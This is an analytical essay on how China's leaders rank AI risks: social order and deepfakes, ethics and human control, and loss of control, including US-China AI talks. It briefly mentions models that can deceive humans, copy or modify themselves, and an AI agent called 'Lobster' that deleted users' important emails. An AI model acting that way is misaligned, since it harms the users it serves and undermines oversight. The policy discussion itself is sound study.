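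The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, set out most of these steps in a July 2025 article on its official WeChat account. Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) summarises the article. The ministry warned that the danger is greatest early in "sensitive social incidents", when emotions are volatile and AI-generated rumours can fill an information vacuum. It accused hostile foreign forces of using deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) to mislead the Chinese public and stir up panic. It also claimed that foreign actors run large numbers of accounts that exploit arguments about gender and labour disputes. The ministry said that tampering with data or algorithms could make AI models give ideologically slanted answers and so help to incite unrest.

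The step from false belief to unrest has the least support. In the Global Times account, the ministry names no incident, date or country, so outsiders cannot check whether any deepfake has led to protests. A counter-espionage agency also has a professional reason to suspect foreigners of causing domestic anger. And officials are partly responsible for the lack of reliable information when they withhold bad news. Xi came close to admitting this in January 2019, when he said that false information would confuse people if accurate and authoritative information did not arrive in time. His remedy was for the official media to publish sooner.

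Signed articles by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, only partly support the case that social order comes first. In 2023 Chen warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change what a population believes. He called online rumours the most prevalent hazard. But the "biggest hidden risk", he wrote, was that attackers could paralyse power, transport and finance, as Liu reported in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*.

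Two years later, Chen listed political infiltration first among the risks to cybersecurity, ahead of cyberattacks, espionage and terrorism. However, according to Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, the greatest external risk was the attempt by certain countries to hold back China's cyber industry.

Chen's longest statement is *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, published in *Qiushi* in April 2026. In a passage on ideology and culture, Chen (2026) wrote that anti-China forces abroad were aiming directly at the Party's leadership and the socialist system. AI comes up in the next passage, on technology, where he described competition between the great powers as "close-quarters combat" and discussed how AI had been used in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. The uses he listed included identifying targets,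 supporting operations and shaping how people think. Chen plainly cares about ideological infiltration, but in this article he presents AI mainly as a matter of national power.

Chen is a minister, ranking below the top leadership, and his job is to warn of threats. If even he treats AI mainly as a matter of foreign rivalry, it is hard to argue that the leaders see it chiefly as a source of domestic disorder.

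### The propagandists' enthusiasm

Xi discussed the internet again on 28 November 2025, at a Politburo study session where the law professor Shi Jianzhong lectured on "online ecosystem governance", the management of what people see and say online. Xi said the online environment was improving overall, but he also wanted officials to "draw our swords" against "online chaos" and break up the businesses that profit from it, according to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). He said in one sentence that AI, big data and other new technologies brought both "new challenges" and "supporting conditions" for this work. He then called for more development of internet technology and better ways of putting research to use.

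The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the readout, concluded that the Party still worries about keeping control of online discussion, but judged that Xi seems to think AI helps that control more than it threatens it. The Taiwanese political scientist Wang Hsin-hsien (2025), in *中共第23次集體學習「加強網絡生態治理」之分析*, put more weight on the political stakes, arguing that the leadership had raised internet security to the level of regime security in a country where 1.12 billion people, almost 80% of the population, are online. These judgements are compatible, because a government can see the internet as a matter of survival and still expect AI to help control it.

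The leaders of the propaganda system seem to expect that. Li Shulei, who heads the Party's Publicity Department and sits on the Politburo, gave the keynote speech at a forum on culture in Shenzhen in May 2026. Officials and scholars there stressed the need to reduce the risks of AI in culture, but much of the discussion was about how AI could drive cultural innovation, as Cao reported in *AI's role in cultural domain discussed* (2026). The next day Li's department hosted a second forum, on AI and the media. Speakers urged news organisations to embrace the technology and to use their influence over public opinion to support the AI industry's growth and governance, according to Cao's *Media urged to embrace AI* (2026). The China Media Project noticed the same mood at a gathering of internet media in Zhengzhou that year and found that Chinese discussion of AI in the media is almost entirely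 about its advantages for production.

All this weakens the claim that the leaders fear AI mainly as a source of disorder, but it does less to weaken the broader claim that they judge AI by its effect on the Party's rule. In 2019 Xi said that the purpose of using AI in newsrooms was to improve the ability to guide opinion. A government interested only in productivity would also want AI there, but to save labour.

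He talks about public feeling in a similar way, as something officials should both learn about and shape. In 2018 he wanted AI to predict what the public needs. In the speech on major risks he asked for work on jobs, schools, health and housing to increase people's "sense of gain, sense of happiness, and sense of security". At the November 2025 session he told departments to get better at using the internet to understand the will of the people. He also asked them to cultivate an online mentality that is confident, reasonable, moderate and inclined to accentuate the positive.

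Xi does not mention what Chinese people think about AI itself in any of these passages, whether as a reason for caution or for speed. Officials may well monitor public opinion of the technology, but these texts do not support the idea that public anxiety about AI is pushing the leadership to act.

### How the worry became a list of risks

Rules are a better test than speeches of how much China's leadership cares about public opinion, because rules slow down companies that the government wants to succeed. China's main regulator of online content, the Cyberspace Administration, is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. Its measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. TC260, a national standards committee, then turned the general duties in those measures into technical requirements, which it published in early 2024.

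In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote the parts that bear on social order. An appendix lists the main risks in training data and model output. One group is content that violates "core Socialist values". It includes, in order, incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system; harm to national security, the national interest or the country's image; threats to national unity and social stability; and the promotion of terrorism and extremism.

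The standard also requires companies to monitor what users type, with keyword lists, classification models and other methods. A company must suspend service to a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information, or inputs obviously designed to make the model produce it, three times in a row or five times in one day.

Beyond social order, the document requires companies to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. However, the sentences that Wasil and Durgin quote on these dangers contain no threshold like the one for unhealthy inputs.

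A broader comparison, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), covers eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, along with 16 policies from nine AI companies. Working by hand, researchers from Stanford, Virginia Tech and other institutions read every line, noted each risk mentioned and grouped similar ones. They identified 314 specific risks and arranged them in four levels from general to detailed.

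Among governments, only China listed "disrupting social order" as a risk category in its rules. The category includes risks such as subverting state authority and damaging state interests. Of the nine companies, only the two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Baidu, covered it in their policies. Their policies also matched more than 90% of the risk categories in the 2023 measures.

The researchers also found that China's research ethics rules are unusual in requiring developers to get an additional ethics review for algorithms "capable of mobilizing public opinion and guiding social consciousness". The requirement depends on how much influence a system could have, regardless of its content, so even an accurate news app could fall under it if its audience were large enough.

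Of the government documents compared, only the American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, had a category for harm to workers. None of the five Chinese texts had an equivalent, so as of mid-2024 China's AI rules covered subversion extensively but did not address the dismissal of workers.

That gives the social-order case some support, but only a limited amount. Four of the five Chinese texts deal with online services and what appears on them, so they were always likely to focus on content. China handles employment through other bodies and documents, and the most detailed of those on AI, the October 2026 guidelines, came out more than two years later. The method also records only whether a text mentions a risk, not how much the drafters cared about it. The American order did not need a category for subversion, since other American laws already deal with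 violent attempts to overthrow the government.

Chinese lawmakers have since written AI into a higher-ranking text, the Cybersecurity Law. In October 2025 the legislature's standing committee added an article, in force from 1 January 2026, that covers support for AI research, ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The political scientist Hung Chin-fu (2026), in *評析近期中國將人工智慧納入《網路安全法》對民主、法治與人權的衝擊*, argues that the choice of this law shows an aim to make AI serve national security and the stability of the regime before it serves citizens. The Cybersecurity Law has been central to China's control of information since 2017, and Hung finds nothing in the new article about privacy, the right to know or ways to appeal.

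The article's location is suggestive, but its wording would be unremarkable in many countries, as Hung acknowledges. China also has a separate law on personal information, so the lack of any mention of privacy is less significant than it first appears.

### What other governments fear too

Much of what Chinese officials do about synthetic content can be explained without a special theory about the Party. Criminals clone voices and swap faces to impersonate celebrities, executives and officials, and consumers lose money. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* treats this kind of fraud as the most commercially significant target of the Cyberspace Administration's 2026 campaign. In 2025 the agency had already gone after swindlers who pose as a victim's relatives, and people who use AI to "resurrect" the dead without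 consent. In April 2026 it published draft rules on digital humans that would require companies to get a person's consent to use their likeness, and a regulator in London or Brussels could have proposed much the same.

The campaign announced on 30 April 2026 was due to run for four months. Its targets included disinformation, violations of children's rights, distorted versions of classic literature and muddled, low-grade material that officials called "digital swill", according to Yicai Global's *China Launches Campaign to Rectify Improper AI Content Production* (2026). Only some of these targets are political.

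The 2024 comparison of risk lists supports the same conclusion. China, the European Union and the United States all named misrepresentation, invasion of privacy, discrimination and criminal use among the risks of AI. Some Chinese scholars see room for cooperation on such risks. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, includes an essay on how China and the United States might work together on AI disinformation. *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, presents an article for a Xinhua think tank and lists individual rights and public perceptions among the things deepfakes put at risk.

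So a worry about deepfakes is not in itself evidence that Chinese leaders put social order first. They differ in what they want to protect. On political harm, the European and American texts focus more on voters, for instance on false claims about who may vote, while the Chinese texts focus on the authority and reputation of the state. In June 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to invent stories about the armed forces. Many governments would have objected to such stories, but Jiang (2026) reports in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* that the regulator's complaint was that they misled the public and damaged the military's image.

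Officials judge content by whether it is positive as well as whether it is true. In January 2019 Xi warned against "false, distorted" information and, in the same sentence, against "negative, erroneous" opinions, which he said would run wild unless correct ones grew stronger. The China Media Project found that "authenticity" at the 2026 forum in Zhengzhou was fundamentally about being positive. An official who thinks this way would object to a viral video of a flooded town because it may be fake and because, even if genuine, it may make people lose faith in the government.

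## The ethical argument that technology must stay a tool of people

Besides the deception caused by deepfakes and rumours, Chinese officials worry that people may rely on accurate, legal and useful AI until they stop judging for themselves. They treat this as a matter of ethics. Xi used that word about AI in his 2018 letter to the World AI Conference but has rarely explained it. The fullest statement of the idea is a July 2026 commentary in *Qiushi* by someone who is not a leader.

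### What officials mean by ethics

Xi returned to the subject when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. One of the four questions he asked the audience was how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, according to the translation *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026). He did not define "ethics". Nine days earlier he had told the country's leading scientists that ethical standards for "key areas" needed clarifying, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), again without details.

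Ministries have supplied most of the content, building on a 2022 document from the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council. Because that document covered the ethics of all science and technology, AI ethics in China includes the conduct of research as well as the behaviour of products. Ten government departments issued review rules for all fields of science in 2023, and ten departments led by the industry ministry announced a version for AI on 3 April 2026. The AI rules apply to research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

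The industry ministry gave its own definition of AI ethics in an explanatory article, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026). The definition has six main parts, and the rules contain questions on each.

| Part of AI ethics | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific or social value, and benefits that justify the risks |
| Fairness | Reasonable choice of training data; safeguards against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨) |
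| Controllability and trustworthiness | Reliable performance in extreme conditions; users who can guide the system and intervene; emergency plans |
| Transparency | Disclosure of the system's purpose, logic and risks |
| Accountability | Logs that let investigators trace what happened; qualified staff |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data during collection, storage and use |

Since March 2022, China has required companies that use algorithms to recommend content to offer a mode for minors that limits what they see and for how long, and to adapt their services for the elderly. Companies must also let users switch off personalised recommendations, and may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). In July 2026, the industry ministry helped launch an international plan on AI ethics. The plan includes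 promises to safeguard women, children, older people and people with disabilities, and to bring ethics into the national education system, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

Emotional dependence on chatbots is a newer concern. The ministry began testing ethics reviews in several provinces in May 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists dependence and algorithmic discrimination as increasingly prominent risks.

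Official writers discuss the loss of human judgement mostly when writing about education. In *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* (Wang Meihua, 2026), a page of interviews and comment in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, the reporter describes teachers who find obvious traces of AI in homework and fear that students will lose the ability to think independently. She compares taking conclusions from a machine to eating bread that someone else has already chewed.

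Ethics can also mean the values that a model expresses. In Shanghai, Xi called for "humanity's common values" to shape AI's values and said the technology should not erode the diversity of civilisations, according to the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026). At home, China's own rules require models to follow "core Socialist values". Xi did not explain to his foreign audience how the two sets of values fit together.

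### "People-centred" and "for the positive and for good"

Two set phrases recur in these texts. "People-centred" is the usual translation of 以人为本, and "for the positive and for good" translates 向上向善, literally "upward and towards good".

The general idea is older than the current wording. China's 2019 principles for AI said that development should aim at the common well-being of humanity. Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and its text, as China (2025) submitted it to a United Nations panel, opens with a similar hope that AI will benefit humanity. In June 2026 an official quoted by China Daily still spoke of being "people-centered and of developing AI for good", without using the word "positive".

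Xi applied the longer phrase to science and technology in general on 8 July and to AI on 17 July. Xinhua translated the same four characters as "positive and ethical progress" the first time and "for the positive and for good" the second, so English readers could easily miss the connection. Xi has not explained what "upward" adds. The word suggests that AI should be uplifting as well as harmless, which resembles the Party's long-standing demand for positive content online.

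The official explanations give developers little practical guidance. Two days after the Shanghai speech, *Qiushi*'s website published an article on the formulas, *推动人工智能以人为本、向上向善* (2026), which mainly repeats Xi's points on growth, security and international cooperation. China News Service's *人工智能向何处去？习近平强调八个字* (2026) reduces the task to maintaining safety and ethical standards while sharing the technology openly and giving people equal access to it.

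Two scholars whom Wang Meihua interviewed were more specific. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University said that developers should consider from the start how people will contribute alongside a system, rather than just be replaced by it, and that those who deploy it should then ask what it means for people and what social value it creates. This is a workable reading of "people-centred". Zhang Weiwei of the China Institute of International Studies proposed judging whether a technology is "good" by asking whether it makes life easier, gives people a greater sense of worth and dignity, and frees their potential. She added that nobody may use it to hurt others. Her test is sensible but doesn't settle hard cases. For example, a companion chatbot might make a lonely widower's life easier but also leave him unwilling to see his neighbours.

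### The *Qiushi* commentary

The commentary *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* (Wen Ping, 2026) appeared under a pen name on 15 July 2026, a week after Xi's speech to the scientists and two days before his speech in Shanghai. Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. In Marx's view, people put their own powers into the machines they build. Machines extend human abilities and free people from labour, and should not turn into a force that dominates them.
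2. AI is no exception. However large the model, it is still the product of human labour and an extension of human intellect.
3. Tools should serve purposes that people set. The *Book of Changes*, an ancient Chinese classic, separates the Way (道), which is "above form", from the implement (器), which is "below form". An implement is fully useful when the Way governs it, but if the implement takes the place of the Way, the Way is lost.
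4. Some people now treat algorithms, data and computing power as the standard for decisions, and think that algorithms should direct business, society and institutions.
5. When AI distributes information, resources and opportunities, and the public can neither understand nor question it, people are no longer its masters. They become "data nodes and objects of computation".
6. Laws and institutions must therefore keep technology in its place as a tool.

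The first step depends on a distinction between *objectification* and *alienation*. A carpenter who makes a chair turns skill into an object, which is objectification. If the carpenter then works in a factory where a machine sets the pace and the worker merely feeds it, a product of human skill controls a human being, which is alienation. Chen Yun, a professor at Fudan University, notes in *AI时代的数智治理* (2026) that Marxism arose against the background of the early industrial revolution, when people were reduced to appendages of machines. Wen Ping extends the complaint from physical to mental work, and asks whether human labour will become an appendage of data labelling.

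The classical argument adds a view of what people are for. Confucius said that "the gentleman is not a vessel", and the character for "vessel" also means "implement". Wen Ping takes him to mean that a person should not be limited to one function. On this reading, efficiency is a poor measure of a human life, and describing people only by their scores and profiles leaves out something important. Other Chinese scholars draw on the same tradition. Wang Qian (2026), for instance, recommends "guiding Shu with Dao" (technique with the Way) in a paper on what AI can do and what it ought to do.

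As remedies, Wen Ping proposes clear legal rules for data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation. Wen Ping also calls for ethics reviews that cover a system's whole life, from research to use, and keep it traceable, explainable and accountable. Companies, in Wen Ping's view, should answer for abuses, and the public should learn enough about algorithms to question their recommendations.

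In the commentary, Wen Ping quotes Xi's 8 July remark about AI's "double-edged sword" effect, and Xi later called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" in Shanghai. The shared vocabulary suggests that the commentary was close to the approved line, though it is not a leader's speech. Xi did not mention Marx, alienation or data nodes in the Shanghai speech, so the philosophy should not be credited to him.

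### Has a tool escaped if people choose to obey it?

Wen Ping's argument has a tension, because if AI is a tool by nature, nobody should need to insist that it remain one. The argument makes better sense if "tool" describes a relationship between people and the machine, which can change while the machine stays the same. On that reading, the danger comes from people's habits and institutions, and would exist even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction.

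However, people can obey a tool without losing control of it. A driver who follows a navigation app down a bad road has delegated a decision, but can take it back at any time by turning round.

Taking it back becomes harder when people lose the skill. A radiologist who has not read a scan unaided for ten years may still have the authority to overrule the AI but no longer know when to. Wen Ping's worry is justified here, because the person keeps formal control without the ability to use it.

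Often, though, the person who obeys a technology is not the one who chose it. A job applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm never agreed to be judged by it. The employer chose the algorithm and can switch it off at any time, so it is still under human control, but one group of humans is using it at the expense of another. Wen Ping's contrast between "humans" and "technology" tends to hide this, although the call for corporate liability shows some awareness of it.

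A third difficulty is that a system can influence a person's choice to obey it. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University discuss an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues argue that AI can gradually reshape a user's feelings and judgement, so the risk does not come from outside, as it does in an accident with an ordinary tool. One disputed case cannot show how common this is, but it weakens the assumption that users remain free to stop using a system.

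The Fudan group goes further and calls the popular view of AI as a tool short-termist and somewhat harmful, because it leads people to overlook dangers that ordinary tools do not pose. They expect a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, to act as a new kind of agent. They propose renegotiable ethical contracts between people and machines, with a superintelligence's vote counting the same as a person's. This proposal is much more speculative than anything in the official documents, but their criticism of the tool view doesn't depend on it. The criticism shows that the tool view is open to challenge within China.

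### What an ethics review can prevent

Under the April 2026 rules, a university or company that develops AI has to set up its own ethics committee or send its projects to an outside review centre. The project leader submits the technical plan, the data sources, an assessment of ethical risks and a promise to respect research integrity. At least five committee members normally attend the review meeting, and they have 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. They generally review approved projects again within a year and can suspend or stop them.

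Three kinds of system also need a second review by experts appointed by the authorities: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems able to sway public opinion; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for dangerous settings. These systems also need follow-up checks, generally at least every six months.

Such a review could catch a hiring model trained only on the records of male employees, or a medical system with no logs. It is much less likely to catch people gradually ceasing to use their own judgement. Reviewers ask whether users can intervene, but the six criteria do not require a company to find out whether they ever do. A system that doctors could overrule but never did might pass easily. Reliance also grows after a product's release, among millions of people the committee has never met.

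The reviewers' independence is another weak point, because the organisations that the rules require to let their committees work independently also appoint and fund them. Companies can also skip the expert review if they already register the system under the rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic content or generative AI and that process covers ethics. The industry ministry says this spares companies unnecessary work, which may be true, but some systems able to sway opinion will get no separate expert ethics check. Yang and colleagues warn that reviews covering a system's whole life easily turn into "paper compliance" and have trouble detecting deeper dependence or the concentration of power.

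Liability may work better in some cases because it gives companies a reason to discourage misplaced trust. Liang told Wang Meihua that some Chinese carmakers had let buyers believe they could take their hands off the wheel, then, after accidents, blamed them for not reading the manual. Carmakers that had to pay would have reason to describe their cars honestly. Liang also pointed to an AI agent nicknamed "Lobster", which became popular early in 2026 and deleted some users' important emails. He would hold designers, developers and providers responsible for such products, as well as users.

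His discussion of more advanced vehicles raises a problem for the ideal of human mastery. He said that in a car that drives itself almost all the time, the system bears the main responsibility and people generally cannot interfere. Surgical robots may eventually work the same way. If a machine is safer without human intervention, keeping it a tool that anyone can override could lead to deaths.

Liang thinks the lasting solution is education. He said rules requiring recommendation systems to show users some random or opposing material might help for a while, but people also need to learn critical thinking. He added that Chinese schools teach too little philosophy and ethics.

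### Ethics and the power of the state

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated a draft of the ethics rules, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. In its introduction to the translation, the center summarises the reviewers' job as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". This summary is narrow, because the rules also deal with bias and privacy, but their statement of scope does include "public order" beside human dignity.

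The final text gives individuals few ways to challenge the state. Only developers whose projects the committee has rejected have a formal right of appeal. Other people can report violations, but a citizen wrongly flagged as a suspect by an AI system has no right under these rules to see the evidence or contest the result. The rules cover research and development, so they seem not to apply to a police force that buys a finished system. None of the six criteria covers whether surveillance is proportionate.

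Human control of technology can be dangerous. In *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress*, Arnet (2026) writes that Iran built a censorship and surveillance system with technological support from Chinese companies, then used facial recognition and AI to crush protests in which at least 7,000 people died. In this account, the technology remained a tool throughout, and the harm came from the people who controlled it.

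Liang gave the best reply in his interview. He said existing law already forbids violations of personal rights whether or not someone uses AI, and cited China's facial recognition rules as an example of regulation that followed full discussion. He also argued that the Chinese approach gives everyone a right to work and a share in the benefits of AI, and contrasted it with Western companies that build first and repair the damage later. Zhang said systemic discrimination was less prominent in China than in Europe and America, but offered no evidence.

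The reply is partly persuasive, because privacy is one of the six criteria and reviewers can refer to a national law on personal information. A right to work may also matter more to a clerk who has lost their job than a right to have an algorithm's decision explained. But these protections are most convincing against companies. When the state uses the technology, other parts of the same state decide what public order requires and supervise the reviewers.

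Official praise for independent thought has the same limit. In her column, Wang Meihua tells readers to watch for machines that present biased information as objective. But Xi wants the Party to guide public opinion, and a citizen who consistently followed Wang's advice would question that guidance too.

### One vocabulary for different fears

Chinese officials argue that people must control technology, and they use this argument to discuss very different problems as if they were one. At work, they use it to support limits on the algorithms that set delivery riders' routes and pay. Geopolitechs reports that audits of ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms now require a way for humans to override the system. In public debate, officials use the same argument to justify checks on algorithms that can mobilise people. Xi applied it to autonomous machines in Shanghai, where he demanded that AI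 remain "always under human control".

Experts in China also use the word "ethics" this broadly. When Wang Meihua asked for the most prominent ethical challenges, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology named fake content, weakened judgement and emotional dependence. Zhang chose the possibility of AI escaping control, and called autonomous weapons the most realistic threat to international peace.

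Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, suggests in DigiChina's *Forum* that the Party may be moving towards a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. She bases this on an essay in the Party's theory journal, apparently the one published under the pen name Wen Ping, and says it holds only if the essay is taken at face value. The pen name makes that caution sensible, but the list of systems needing expert review supports her reading because it groups emotional influence, public opinion and machine autonomy together.

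The word "ethics" covers so much that it is a poor guide to leaders' priorities. A leader who calls for stronger ethics may be thinking of delivery riders' pay, teenagers' homework, political rumours or machines that escape human control, and Xi's remarks to the scientists in July could equally have covered gene editing. The problems also need different remedies. Regulators can inspect a delivery company's software and order changes, but Zhang pointed out that military secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a person or a machine made the final decision to attack.

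## The case that loss of control now ranks alongside domestic worries

Xi's known warnings that AI could escape human control date from 2026. He used the term "loss of control" (失控) in Shanghai that July, and by late November he had twice told US President Donald Trump that humans must keep control of AI. One argument that this danger now ranks alongside jobs and social order is that Xi gave these warnings himself, whereas the most explicit statements about AI and employment come from the State Council and its ministers. The published texts are good evidence that his concern has grown, but weaker evidence that it now equals the older worries, mainly because Xi has not publicly described what losing control of AI would look like or how much harm it could do.

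### From "unprecedented" risks to a named danger

Xi used stronger language about risk at the Politburo's second session on AI, on 25 April 2025, than he had at the first in 2018. According to Xinhua's readout, he said AI brought an unprecedented opportunity but also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical standards, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He named no particular risk, and most of the readout is about computer chips, basic research, industrial uses and talent.

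Chinese officials already handle natural disasters in roughly this way. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, monitoring might mean keeping logs that would show if it probed computers it had no reason to touch. A warning would go to the company and the regulator, and the emergency response would be to suspend the agent. But Xi has not explained what he has in mind, and the wording alone does not show that he was thinking of AI escaping human control. The October 2026 guidelines on employment also include early-warning models and emergency plans, but for mass unemployment.

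Xi returned to the same three systems in his speech on future industries on 30 January 2026, this time aiming them at named risks, first among them technology slipping out of control. He wanted regulators to give innovators room while managing them well. He also said that officials who did not follow technological trends would be like the blind men feeling an elephant, and that such fast-changing technologies demand more of the Party's ability to lead.

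That warning covered all the new industries, not only AI. Its date is also uncertain, because the phrase was missing from January's readout. Xi may have used it in January, or someone may have added or sharpened it before publication on 1 June. Either way, the leadership wanted officials to read it by the summer.

On 8 July Xi spoke in Beijing at a meeting that included the national science and technology awards. He mainly argued that research should be "application-oriented" and that universities should work closely with companies, as People's Daily Online's *Scientists vow quicker path to applications* (2026) reported. But he also said that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly apparent. *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks*, a note from the consultancy Trivium China (2026), describes this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

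That reading is reasonable but slightly too strong. A double-edged sword stands for benefits as well as harms, so Xi may have meant that both were becoming clearer with AI. Still, he was describing something people could already see, which he had not done in April 2025.

Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The second of four main points in the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is about risk. Xi asked governments to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", meaning those that arise within AI systems and those that follow from their use. He called again for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he remarked on the "staggering speed" of AI's progress and said that governments must "constantly refine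 measures to forestall loss of control".

Xi also used the passage on risk to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint China often makes about American restrictions on technology. But the rest of the passage is harder to attribute to diplomacy, because most of it repeats what he had already told the Politburo.

The best evidence that Xi's priorities have changed is probably the difference between his 2018 letter and his 2026 speech to the same conference. Employment was one of the issues he raised in the letter. The speech was many times longer, but he did not mention employment or social unrest in it. The dangers he mentioned were misuse, loss of control, damage to cultural diversity, and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. There were foreign guests on both occasions, so a reluctance to discuss layoffs at home in front of them probably does not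 explain the omission.

The comparison has its limits. By July 2026 the State Council had a five-year employment plan that covered AI, and its guidelines on AI and jobs were on the way, so Xi had less need to raise the subject himself. The 2018 letter was also too brief to show what he cared about most.

### What Xi told Trump

After Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. According to The Wire China, American media reported that the summit's agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, though neither government had confirmed this. If the reports were right, the two sides discussed unpredictable AI behaviour two months before Xi raised the danger in Shanghai.

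In public remarks at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) called this the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, but Xi did not mention such a threat in the remarks it quoted.

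In the private talks, Xi told Trump that humans must keep control of AI and that the two countries should exchange views on its risks and benefits and jointly prevent its misuse. The most alarming sentence in the Chinese readout is attributed to Trump: "AI concerns the future of humanity". Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

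At the September meeting, the two sides also agreed to hold their next AI dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel is some evidence that Xi takes runaway AI seriously, because a government that regarded it as a mere talking point would have less reason to arrange a way of reporting accidents to its main rival.

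The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi told Trump that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI security risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese readout lists this point last, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. In the September readout, AI had its own paragraph.

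A day earlier, Xi had addressed business leaders in the same city. In the innovation passage of *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), he praised the region's large AI models and called for closer cooperation on AI to drive growth, but gave no warning about AI.

American officials described two agreements between Trump and Xi that do not appear in the Chinese readout. On 20 November Trump said at a press conference that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The same day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China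 Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

American descriptions of Xi's views may be unreliable. In September the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported. But in the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, Xi still uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, and only Trump speaks of super intelligence. Bessent may have been describing a real understanding about weapons, or he may have been overstating Xi's sentence about human control.

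Even setting aside the American claims, Xi made the same demand for human control at meetings in July, September and November. In a political system that relies on fixed phrases, such repetition suggests the leadership has settled on a position. Xi is not known to have raised the subject since November.

### How specialists read the change

In a DigiChina forum published soon after the Shanghai speech, the China specialist Rebecca Arcesati said the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She noted that he had already warned about future technologies in general in January. "Controllable" (可控) had been in Chinese AI policy for years and could refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She considered "loss of control" more specific, and probably best understood as the risk of AI systems themselves going wrong.

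Arcesati thought the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" might show that Xi was worried about flaws in model design or unpredictable behaviour. But she thought it was unclear whether China's leaders share the international AI safety community's concern that an advanced system might pursue goals its makers never intended.

Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, focused more on the order of Xi's speech. She wrote that safety had tended to come at the end of leaders' remarks or to receive "a dutiful nod" along with other governance topics. In Shanghai Xi gave the risks a prominent place, and he had also given AI safety more substantive attention at the science conference a few days before. Lu called the change "subtle but meaningful".

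Her description fits the earlier texts. In April 2025 Xi turned to risk only after covering research, industry, data and talent, and in January 2026 risk was part of the last of his five points. Her description fits the later texts less well, given where AI came in the Shenzhen readout. But a summary of a meeting between presidents has to cover many subjects, so AI's position in it does not necessarily mean that Xi had lost interest.

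Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thought Xi had made it very clear that AI regulation, ethics and governance now mattered much more within the government. She expected more testing of what models can do before their release, and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release at all. If loss of control worries the leadership as much as unrest does, outsiders should eventually see regulators become as willing to hold back a dangerously capable model as one that criticises the Party.

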